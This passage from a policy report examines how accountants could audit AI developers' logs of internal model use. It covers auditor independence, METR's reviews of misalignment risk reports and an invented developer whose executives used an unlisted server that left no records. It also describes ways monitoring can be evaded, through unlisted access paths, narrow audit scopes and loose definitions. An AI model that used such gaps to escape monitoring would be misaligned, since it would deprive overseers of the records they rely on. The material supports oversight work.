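A separate rule covers people who work for both the firm and its client. WICPA's *PEEC releases guidance on attest client association* (2025) explains that from September 15, 2026, the people closest to an engagement may not work for the client at the same time, with some exceptions. No partner or professional employee of the firm may hold a key position at the client. A firm therefore couldn't examine a developer's log reviews while lending the developer an employee to manage them.

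### The large firms' ties to AI developers

PwC announced in May 2024 that it would become the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and the product's largest customer. Deloitte said in October 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 of its people. The large accounting firms also audit several companies that build frontier models. EY audited the 2024 accounts of Alphabet and Meta, and Deloitte audited Microsoft's.

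Some of these ties matter more than others. The table applies the AICPA's general rules to usage records, which requires judgment because no ethics committee has ruled on such an engagement.

| Tie to the developer | Would it bar the examination? |
|---|---|
| The firm, or someone on the team, owns the developer's shares | Yes, however few |
| The firm resells the developer's models or markets joint services with it | Yes, if the arrangement is material to either of them |
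| The firm designed the logging system or ran log reviews during the period | Almost certainly |
| A team member worked for the developer during the period | That person can't take part, but the firm can |
| The firm's staff use the developer's models as ordinary customers | Not by itself, but it calls for safeguards |
| The firm audits the developer's accounts | No, but independent directors should approve the extra work and watch the combined fees |

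A reseller has a conflict of interest because a bad report could hurt its own sales. An ordinary customer is in a better position, provided it pays ordinary prices. If a developer gave an accounting firm a discount that no similar customer could get, the firm would risk losing that discount by issuing a bad report.

A firm that relies on the developer's model for its daily work might also use it to plan its tests, and the auditors' questions could then end up in the developer's logs. The auditors should use a different company's model, or one that runs on machines the developer can't see.

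Smaller attestation firms are less likely to have a sales alliance with an AI developer. One such firm, Schellman, issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and already knows something about how Anthropic works. But a large contract would make up more of a small firm's income than of a large firm's, and fear of losing it could influence the auditor as much as an alliance would.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

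Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), so its financial auditor must now meet SEC and PCAOB rules as well. The SEC's rule on business relationships is stricter than the AICPA's. Under the SEC's rule, a financial auditor may buy from its client as an ordinary customer and sell it permitted professional services, but may not have any other direct business relationship, whatever its size. Anthropic's financial auditor therefore couldn't resell Claude.

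The listing also creates a body better suited to commission an examination. A listed company must have an audit committee of independent directors, which hires and oversees the financial auditor and approves any other work the auditor does for the company. Newly listed companies have up to a year to make every committee member independent.

These rules apply even though the founders keep a great deal of power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organized by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. However, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects and removes most of the directors. An audit committee drawn from those directors would be better placed to question the chief executive than one drawn from directors the founders could replace.

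If Anthropic voluntarily hired a different firm to examine its usage records, that firm would normally follow the AICPA's rules. It would still have to check its staff's investments, because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly.

Before the sale, Anthropic warned investors in its preliminary prospectus, filed on October 26, that its monitoring doesn't cover all of its deployments, according to *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026), an opinion piece on the company's accountability. An auditor could start by asking for a list of the deployments that aren't monitored.

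### Skills, specialists and internal auditors

Much of the work is ordinary IT auditing. In their internal audit paper, introduced in the criteria section, Gomez and colleagues class audits of logging and access controls as "system-level". They judge that traditional IT and security audit skills transfer well to these audits, and that they require less frontier AI expertise than tests of a model's behavior. An experienced auditor already knows how to check deletion settings, permissions and departed employees' accounts.

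Other parts of the work need rarer skills. Someone has to know how researchers load weights on a cluster and which shortcuts they would take when the approved software was slow. Someone also has to be able to read a long agent transcript and recognize that a harmless-looking series of commands adds up to an attack. Reviews of executives also need an investigator who is used to awkward interviews.

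An accountant can bring in outside specialists for these tasks. The attestation standards require the accountant to evaluate a specialist's competence and objectivity, agree with the specialist on the work, and judge whether the results are good enough. The accountant remains solely responsible for the opinion, and a clean report can't refer to the specialist to share that responsibility.

Outside specialists face looser independence rules than the attest engagement team. Mullins reports in *PEEC adopts revised definition of 'attest engagement team'* that, for engagements beginning on or after December 15, 2026, the team explicitly excludes outside specialists and the client's internal auditors, so rules written for team members don't automatically apply to them. A former OpenAI researcher who still held OpenAI shares might be the person best able to find an unlogged path to the models, and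 only the auditor's judgment of that person's objectivity could keep them off the engagement. The contract should set the same limits on shares and past employment for specialists as for the team.

The developer's internal auditors can help too, if the company has any. An internal audit function checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues compare staffing it in-house, outsourcing it entirely, and combining an internal head of audit with outside experts. Using in-house staff exposes fewer secrets, but people outside the company have more reason to doubt their independence. Gomez and colleagues favor the mixed arrangement because the head of audit can give each expert only the access that person needs.

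At Larkfield AI, the fictional developer, internal auditors could compare weight-loading records with the usage log every month. The outside auditor would assess how objective, competent and systematic they were, then repeat some of their comparisons. This would save a lot of time on routine sessions. The outside auditor should test the executives' sessions directly, because those executives run the company that employs the internal auditors. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett, who had earlier identified the same difficulty in preserving independence at fast-moving, founder-led developers.

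### What the auditor must see

An auditor who accepts whatever files the developer exports can't do the tests in the last two sections. The auditor needs:

- read-only access to the log, its protected copy, and the storage, scheduler, login and gateway records, to run searches without the developer's help
- full transcripts of the sessions selected for testing
- the history of settings, permissions and exemptions
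- private interviews with researchers and log administrators
- the reviewers' files and the minutes of the board committee that receives them

There is now a precedent for giving outside evaluators deep access to an AI developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people would work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. An auditor of usage records would need wider access to logs than an ordinary employee should have, but perhaps less access to the models.

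Auditors normally keep evidence in their own files, which would be a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two such incidents involving its own systems. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. An auditor could instead read transcripts only on the developer's premises and take away just record numbers, hashes and written conclusions. The developer would then have to preserve the originals so that a later inspector could check them against the hashes.

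**Personal data.** For most tests, the developer could replace employees' names with codes. The auditor needs real names to check that records identify the right person and to select executives' sessions, so one or two members of the audit team could hold the key. The developer and auditor should also agree in advance on what to do if a transcript reveals an employee's illness or a complaint about a manager; in most cases, they should do nothing.

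**Security clearance.** Some developers run models for governments on classified networks. The government controls who may see the records of that use, so a developer can't decide alone to show them to an auditor. Large accounting firms employ people with clearances, but they couldn't tell an uncleared partner what they found, and the partner would then have no basis for signing the opinion. Either the partner needs a clearance too, or the report should say that it excludes those networks. The exclusion is serious if an executive can use the networks for the developer's own business.

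### Can readers trust SOC work?

A license doesn't guarantee careful work. The accounting profession has warned about firms that issue SOC reports quickly and in large numbers. If a firm has 20 auditors who each work 225 days a year, and it issues 500 reports a year, each report gets an average of nine working days. An auditor couldn't investigate a frontier developer's cluster in that time, let alone interview its researchers and trace alerts to the board.

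Compliance software adds a conflict of interest. Vendors sell programs that collect evidence and draft policies for a SOC 2 examination, and some also introduce customers to auditors. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor has a reason not to question evidence from that vendor's software. The auditor may also test only what the software collects, which would leave out any access path not connected to the software. For usage records, the auditor should find its own clients and take evidence directly from the developer's systems.

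Accounting firms that do this work also undergo peer review, usually every three years, in which another firm inspects a selection of their engagements. The selection must include a SOC 2 examination if the firm does any. It wouldn't have to include a separate examination of usage records under AT-C 205, and a peer reviewer might know nothing about training clusters. The developer could ask the auditor to volunteer the engagement for inspection and to publish how many hours it took and how many of them specialists worked.

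### METR and other reviewers who aren't accountants

METR has come closest to examining from outside how developers manage the risks of internal use. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR has also repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports, which include claims about monitoring. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal usage and the important limitations of that monitoring.

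*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assessed Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

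That review had important limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, although it removed nothing. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They saw this weakness without examining the logs, while the public couldn't see it, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access to usage records.

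METR's access has since improved. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the team now in its offices. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of its risk report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

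Anthropic can still require large redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had required redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. An auditor of usage records should insist on the same right, so that readers know to trust the rest of a report less when something important is missing.

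Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that accountants' rules would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

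The point about social ties is fair, and METR could publish rules for them. But such ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, and METR has been willing to criticize. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The point about authority applies to accountants too, since a developer that commissions a voluntary examination can choose not to commission another.

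Commercial reviewers can have closer ties to developers than METR has. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, while saying that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. An accounting firm with an alliance like this would probably have to turn down an examination of Anthropic's usage records.

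Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone can cleanly check. This is a strong objection to asking an accountant for an opinion on whether a model is safe, but a much weaker one to auditing usage records, because an auditor can check whether each load of a model's weights has a matching record.

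The most credible team would combine accountants and AI researchers. An accounting firm without a sales alliance would lead the examination, test the controls and sign the opinion. Researchers from a group such as METR would work for the firm as specialists, looking for unlisted access paths and reading the difficult transcripts. If the same researchers were also assessing the developer's models, they should disclose that, and the firm should have someone else check any finding that affected their earlier work.

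### Where this falls among the AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly to the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and a starting point for all frontier AI |
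| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Agreed-upon procedures on a few hundred sessions that the developer supplied would be roughly AAL-1. A full examination, with direct access to storage and login records, would come closer to AAL-2 in access and skepticism. It could be a component of an AAL-2 audit but wouldn't reach that level by itself, because AAL-2 also requires a broad assessment of the company's risks and this examination has one narrow subject.

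An accountant's reasonable assurance describes how much evidence supports a particular opinion, such as that the log covers 99.9% of requests through the chat tool. It doesn't correspond to any one level, because a reader could have good reason to trust that opinion and still know little about whether the whole company was deceiving its auditors.

The AAL proposal also warns that audit conclusions become outdated, and recommends that they expire when their key assumptions stop holding. An annual opinion on usage records should state the conditions under which it expires. If Larkfield replaced its agent system in March, the previous year's opinion would provide little evidence about the new system, and Larkfield shouldn't keep showing that opinion to customers without explaining the change.

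### Who should pay

The developer would normally pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the developer happy. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models. They also recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

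Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose each auditor. An auditor's next contract would then depend less on giving a favorable report. But developers would try to influence whoever ran the body. Many large firms are also tied to one developer or another, so the body might have only two or three auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB that could set standards for auditors and revoke their accreditation. It could choose auditors as well, but it would then be partly responsible for the quality of the firms it was supposed to discipline.

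Insurers or large customers could pay for the attestation, and they would want to hear bad news. But they might care mostly about their own losses, and an executive's plan to pressure legislators may not cause them any. Donors pay for much of METR's work, so it doesn't have to rely on developers' fees, but it does depend on the donors' priorities. A yearly examination at every frontier developer would be a large and permanent expense for a charity.

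Until there is a common fund, the developer will probably have to pay, so it matters more who can hire and fire the auditor. A committee of independent directors should choose the firm for a fixed term of perhaps three years and agree on the fee before the work starts. Listed companies in the US must announce when their financial auditor resigns or is dismissed, and the auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. A developer could promise the same for the auditor of its usage records. If the chief executive then wanted to replace the auditor with a more agreeable firm, the auditor could tell the public why it left.

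## The auditor's report, its readers and the laws that could call for it

Outsiders learn the result of an examination only through the auditor's report. No law specifically requires a report on usage records, but Illinois will require a broader annual audit starting in 2028, and a developer could commit itself sooner.

### What the report contains

Under the PCAOB text, an examination report must have a title that includes the word "independent". It identifies the subject matter, the party responsible for it and the professional standards the auditor followed, then gives the opinion, the firm's signature and the date. It must also state any significant reservations the auditor has.

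The opinion takes one of four forms. The definitions below adapt those in the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a standard for financial audits, to the fictional developer Larkfield AI.

| Opinion | Meaning | What might lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmodified** | The controls met the criteria in all material respects. | A storage failure destroyed six hours of records, and Larkfield noticed and explained it. |
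| **Qualified** | The controls met the criteria except for a stated problem. | Nobody reviewed sessions from one cluster in August. |
| **Adverse** | The controls did not meet the criteria. | Researchers ran models on three unlisted clusters all year. |
| **Disclaimer** | The auditor gives no opinion. | Larkfield lost the storage records the auditor needed to test completeness. |

An unmodified opinion means the auditor found nothing serious enough to change the conclusion, though there may have been smaller problems. A reader who wants to know about those needs the optional list of tests and results.

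Missing evidence can also lead to a qualified opinion if the gap is limited. But if the developer causes the gap by significantly restricting the auditor's work, the auditor should generally disclaim an opinion or withdraw under the PCAOB text. Without this rule, Larkfield could withhold its executives' records, accept a qualification about them and publish a mostly favorable report. Readers should take a disclaimer as seriously as an adverse opinion, because nobody outside the company knows what the missing evidence would have shown.

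### Two executives and an unlisted server

Suppose Larkfield logged all ordinary staff use in 2027. On March 1, an engineer set up a server so two executives could try an unreleased model. Nobody added the server to the inventory of access paths, and it created no usage records. The engineer erased the server six weeks later.

The auditor discovers this the following winter, because the storage system recorded the server loading the model's weights and the usage log has no matching entry. Login records show that only the two executives used the server. They say they were testing how well the model wrote speeches. That may be true, but no transcripts exist to confirm it.

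Here is how the finding fares under the most relevant of the ten illustrative criteria:

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| **1. Inventory** | Failed. The server wasn't on the list. |
| **4. Completeness** | Passed, because it covers only listed paths. |
| **8. Executives** | Passed on the numbers. The reviewer read 25 of each executive's logged sessions that quarter. |
| **9. Exemptions** | Failed. Nobody approved one, and an approved exemption would have expired after 30 of the 42 days. |
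| **10. Escalation** | Failed. The engineer's manager knew about the server, but nobody told the independent directors. |

The completeness criterion doesn't expose the problem, although it seems the most relevant. If Larkfield had dropped the inventory and exemptions to simplify the engagement, the auditor might have had no criterion for assessing the missing sessions.

At the executives' usual rate of use, the six-week gap amounts to about 460 missing sessions out of 40 million, or 0.001%. The gap is still material because staff knew about the path and no technical failure explains the executives' missing records. Under Larkfield's criteria, either fact makes a gap material at any size.

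The auditor therefore cannot issue an unmodified opinion. The choice between a qualified and an adverse opinion is harder. The problem involved one server and two people, and the controls worked for everyone else, which favors a qualified opinion. But outsiders care about these controls largely because they are supposed to bind executives, and their failure to do so here favors an adverse opinion.

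The auditor's opinion should depend on why the server was left off the list. If the engineer forgot to register it, and a thorough search finds no others, a qualified opinion seems right. If an executive told the engineer to leave it off, the auditor can no longer rely on any control that requires staff to say no to an executive, and an adverse opinion would be more honest.

In the first case, the report might read:

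> **Basis for qualified opinion.** From March 1 to April 11, 2027, two executives used an unreleased model on a server that was not in Larkfield's inventory. The server created no usage records. Larkfield had not approved an exemption and did not report the server to its independent directors. We could not determine what the executives asked the model. **Qualified opinion.** In our opinion, except for the matter described above, Larkfield's controls over usage records met the criteria in Appendix A, in all material respects, from January 1 to December 31, 2027.

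Larkfield could have avoided this paragraph by choosing a narrower scope. Each of these would probably have produced an unmodified opinion:

| Narrower scope | Why it misses the server |
|---|---|
| Use through the chat tool, the internal API and the agent system | The server is none of these. |
| Use of models that Larkfield sells or plans to sell | Larkfield had no plans to release this model. |
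| Use by research and engineering staff | The executives belong to neither group. |
| Controls from July 1 to December 31 | The server no longer existed. |

None of these opinions would be false. A careful reader could at least question the first three scopes, but the last looks ordinary because a company's first report often covers six months. The board should therefore require each period to begin the day after the previous one ends.

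### Who can read it

A **general-use** report is for anyone. A **restricted-use** report names its intended readers and warns everyone else not to rely on it. Under the PCAOB text, the auditor must restrict a report if there is no written assertion or if only some readers can obtain or properly understand the criteria. The text also allows the auditor to restrict any other report.

The restriction is a warning and doesn't keep the report secret. The auditor isn't responsible for controlling where the client sends the report, so a developer that wants confidentiality needs a separate agreement with each reader.

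Larkfield should ask for a general-use report with the opinion and a separate, restricted report with the detailed tests and the exact warning signs that trigger a review. If the auditor combined them into one report, the PCAOB text would require the auditor to restrict all of it.

| Reader | What they could receive |
|---|---|
| **Independent directors** | Both reports, the names of the people involved and the record numbers, so that they can look up transcripts |
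| **A regulator** | Both reports, in confidence, with names if it is investigating |
| **Customers** | The general-use report; large customers could also receive the restricted one under a confidentiality agreement |
| **Employees** | The general-use report, figures on how often reviewers opened staff transcripts, and a way to contact the auditor |
| **The public** | The general-use report, including the criteria, the scope and any material failure |

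In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn that describing defenses against insiders could help malicious insiders get around them. They recommend giving regulators that information in a confidential annex, separate from the reporting on misbehaving models, which is more suitable for a public summary.

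This reasoning justifies withholding how a control works, but not whether it failed. Larkfield could leave out how the engineer connected the server to the weights, but it should disclose that two executives used a model without leaving records. The contract with the auditor should specify in advance what can be withheld, because the executives will have a personal stake in that decision once a failure is found.

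### What an opinion on last year is worth today

Larkfield's report on 2027 might be dated February 25, 2028, almost a year after the executives began using the server. By then the model could be on sale or obsolete. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of its Mythos Preview model for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. A yearly report will usually arrive long after such a period ends, so it can deter misuse and help investigators, but it won't stop misuse in progress.

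The opinion covers the controls only up to December 31, but two kinds of event between then and the auditor's signature can still matter. In January, an administrator might reveal that a third executive had also used the server. This could change the opinion because it is new information about the period examined. Or Larkfield might switch to a new agent system on January 20 and find that it logs nothing. That problem arose after the period, so it would not normally change the opinion, but the report could mislead readers unless Larkfield disclosed the switch. The PCAOB text requires the auditor to ask about such events, but not to search for them.

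After the report date, the auditor has no duty to keep up with events. An auditor who later learns of something that was already true when the report came out "may wish to consider" the guidance for financial auditors on late discoveries. This gives readers little protection, so the contract should require Larkfield to tell the auditor within five days about any newly discovered gap in a period already examined, and should let the auditor withdraw the opinion publicly.

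### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe the two laws as substantially identical in wording, which is true of most of the provisions on internal use. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

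Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer handles risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

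The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice binds only companies that have signed it, although other developers must still comply with the AI Act. Delaney and colleagues find it less clear that the code applies to internal use, but several parts of it suggest that it does. It counts a signatory's own use of a model as use. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how a model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and must protect against insider threats.

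Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, copies California's language on internal use and adds an annual independent audit starting January 1, 2028.

| | Records the developer must keep | Independent review |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (California) | The unredacted versions of anything it redacts, for five years | The framework must describe the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. No audit. |
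| **RAISE Act** (New York) | The same | The same |
| **Code of Practice** (EU) | Documentation of each model, its evaluations and its safeguards, for at least 10 years after release | Outside evaluators must test models, with some exceptions. No audit of usage records. |
| **Safety Measures Act** (Illinois) | As in California, plus the full audit report for as long as a model is deployed and five years more | A yearly audit of compliance with the act, including an assessment of internal controls |

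None of the four expressly requires a record of each use. A developer could delete every staff transcript after a week and still meet its record-keeping duties under SB 53, unless it had promised in its own framework to keep them.

The state laws also define catastrophic risk in a way that leaves out much insider misuse. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". This definition covers some insiders, such as one who gets help with a bioweapon, but it largely misses the kind of power grab that worries Forethought. An executive who used a model to work out how to pressure legislators, for example, would be overseeing it closely, so its actions would not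 qualify.

### Whether an attestation report would satisfy them

Neither California nor New York requires an audit, so the report would not fulfill a legal duty in either state, but it could still be useful. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that outsiders without access to a company's models and systems struggle to confirm what it reports about them. A developer could attach the auditor's opinion to its quarterly summary, so that the state had more than the company's word that its logging worked. The developer would still have to assess the risks itself.

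The IAPS guide sorts evidence about insiders by means (what the models could help them do), motive and opportunity. Opportunity includes how many people have each level of access and how the company monitors and logs their use. The auditor's opinion would fit here, because an examination would cover much of this evidence. It couldn't show how dangerous the models were or whether the company had vetted its staff. The guide acknowledges that its recommendations on insiders go beyond current industry practice.

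In the EU, a signatory could use the report to support its description of its security measures. The report wouldn't replace outside tests of what a model can do.

In Illinois, the report could become part of the compulsory audit. The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviations and assess internal controls in detail. The act requires a developer to follow its own framework, so an auditor would have to check any promise in it to log internal use. Without such a promise, the auditor might pay little attention to the logs. A developer can therefore largely decide whether Illinois requires an audit of its usage records.

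The same mechanism works in New York, even without a compulsory audit. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. Larkfield could add this sentence to its framework:

> Each year, an independent accountant will examine our controls over records of internal model use, including use by executives, and we will publish the opinion.

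If Larkfield then skipped a year, it would break the law as well as its promise. It could delete the sentence, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Including such a sentence is probably the easiest way for a developer to make the engagement hard to abandon.

Unlike an accountant's examination, the Illinois audit doesn't require a licensed accountant or one of the four forms of opinion, though the act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, but can insist that the auditor read it on the premises. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers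 consider a trial audit before the duty begins. 2027 would be a good year for a trial that includes usage records.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would require an outside verifier to check each year whether a developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk contradicted the verifier's findings. The verifier, instead of the developer, would publish the summary. The bill doesn't appear to have become law.

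California passed two laws on auditors in September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may perform a "covered AI audit", an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Neither law appears to require a developer to hire an auditor. But if Larkfield's framework promised logging, an accounting firm that examined the logs in 2029 might have to register first.

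### Commitments a developer could make without a new law

**A board resolution** is the fastest route. The independent directors could pass something like this at their next meeting:

> The audit committee will commission an examination of usage records each year and choose the auditor. Management may not narrow the scope or end the engagement. The company will publish the general-use report by March 31, or explain why there isn't one.

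A later board could repeal it, but the fixed date would make a missing report obvious.

**Investors** have the most influence before they invest. A fund about to invest $2 billion in Larkfield could make the annual report a condition of the deal, with a right to appoint a director if the auditor gave an adverse opinion. Lenders could set similar terms. People who buy shares on the stock market have no such contract and can do little more than support a shareholder proposal, which is usually only advisory.

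A government contract could require the developer to deliver the report. An agency that relies on a model has an interest in who else can use it, and with what safeguards. The contract should also require a public version, because the agency might keep the findings to itself.

**A settlement** is the most binding of these routes. If an attorney general accused Larkfield of ignoring its own framework, they might agree on a smaller penalty and five years of examinations. The state could approve the auditor and the criteria, and Larkfield couldn't cancel the examinations. But settlements come only after a suspected violation, and a regulator might never suspect one at a company with poor logs.

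### If the assertion is false

Signing the assertion carries legal risk. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A false assertion about the logs could break these rules if Larkfield's framework relied on logging to control dangerous uses, but might not if the logs had nothing to do with the framework or catastrophic risk.

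New York's maximum penalties, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, are small for a company with billions in revenue. Other laws could cost it more. Shareholders of a listed company could sue if a false claim had inflated the share price. A company that lied to obtain payment under a US federal contract could owe three times the government's losses.

The state laws make an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If Larkfield's head of compliance signed the assertion after asking every team about its access paths, and nobody mentioned the executives' server, the exception would probably apply. It would be much harder to invoke if one of the two executives had signed instead.

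Lawyers may therefore advise a developer not to assert anything. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports can become roadmaps for regulators and that their findings may serve as evidence in investigations and lawsuits. A developer that finds an unlisted server also has to deal with the consequences of knowing about it.

That advice makes sense for a company that says nothing publicly about its logs. It makes less sense for one that already publishes figures, such as OpenAI's 99.9% coverage of internal coding traffic, because the company can also be liable for a misleading figure in a blog post. An examination gives management a chance to find the mistake first, and a qualified opinion that discloses a six-week gap is safer than a public claim that the logs have no gaps.

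## How similar engagements have worked in other industries

Auditors have tested technology companies' claims about their own conduct against criteria written for that purpose. VPN providers have hired auditors to check their promises to keep no logs. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to hire an auditor, and the EU requires the largest online platforms to commission an audit every year.

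| | NordVPN | Facebook | Very large platforms in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who ordered the work** | The company | The FTC, in a 2012 order | EU law |
| **Standard** | ISAE 3000 in recent years | US attestation standards | An EU regulation on these audits; X's auditor also used ISAE 3000 |
| **Source of the criteria** | The company's own promise | The FTC's order, which the company turned into specific controls | EU law, with much of the interpretation left to the company |
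| **Frequency** | Six times since 2018 | Every two years | Every year |

### VPN providers that promise to keep no logs

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a customer's internet traffic through the provider's servers, which hides it from the customer's internet company. The provider could record all of that traffic, so many providers promise not to. An AI developer would claim the opposite, that it records every internal use of its models. In both cases, though, only the company can see the records, and a single counterexample disproves the claim.

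PwC examined NordVPN's no-logs promise in 2018 and 2020, according to VPNOverview's *NordVPN completes third audit verifying its no logs claim*, and Deloitte has done so since. NordVPN (2026) says it passed the latest engagement, which it describes as giving reasonable assurance. Large accounting firms are evidently willing to give a high level of assurance on a narrow claim about a technology company's logs, even when no law requires it.

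For the latest engagement, Deloitte interviewed employees and looked at server settings, technical logs and the process for setting up new servers, according to Tom's Guide's *NordVPN completes sixth no-logs audit*. A provider may run thousands of servers from a few standard configurations, so if the setup process is sound, the auditor can learn something about servers it did not inspect.

The main weakness is timing. When Deloitte did its first engagement, NordVPN explained that practitioners "can only report on what they saw when they were given access". NordVPN and press reports give these dates for Deloitte's access:

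| Year | Access | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | November 21 to December 10 | 20 |
| 2023 | November 30 to December 7 | 8 |
| 2024 | November 18 to December 20 | 33 |
| 2025 | November 10 to December 12 | 33 |

The examinations of NordVPN covered 94 days in four years, or about 6% of the time, and always took place in November or December. There is no sign that NordVPN behaved differently in other months, but a dishonest provider would have known when to expect an examination.

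Longer visits would only partly solve this. If a provider kept secret logs in June and erased them in October, an auditor who arrived in November might find nothing. An AI developer's usage records are easier to test after the fact, because an auditor who visits in November can ask for June's records. The auditor should still choose the dates of some visits. PureVPN, another provider, says its auditor can inspect it without notice.

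No public evidence appears to contradict NordVPN's no-logs claim. In 2019, the company disclosed that an intruder had broken into one of its rented servers in Finland in March 2018, months before PwC's first engagement. NordVPN said the server held no activity logs, which supports its claim. But customers would have been wrong to treat a favorable report on logging as proof that the service was secure.

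Police investigations have sometimes tested VPN providers' no-logs claims harder than accountants have. Turkish investigators seized an ExpressVPN server after the assassination of Russia's ambassador in 2016 and, according to the company, found no customer logs. PureVPN had advertised that it kept no logs of what its customers did, but an FBI affidavit in 2017 showed that its records had helped link a stalking suspect's home and workplace to the same account. PureVPN could reply that these were records of connections, not activity.

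An AI developer could exploit a definition in the same way, by truthfully saying that it logs every "session" while defining a session to exclude scheduled jobs. Publicity about a passed audit rarely includes the definitions. NordVPN showed its full fifth report only to people who logged in to a Nord account.

### What PwC's Facebook assessment missed

The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. Under the resulting settlement, which became final in 2012, Facebook had to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy program every two years for 20 years, and it chose PwC as the assessor.

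In its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request. By then it was publicly known that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had acquired data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app.

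Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) points out that the app had collected the data in 2014, before the period PwC was examining, so it would be unfair to blame this assessment for missing the collection. But Facebook's executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, ten months into the period, and CBS News reported that the company didn't tell the affected users at the time. An assessment of the privacy program should have covered how Facebook handled that discovery.

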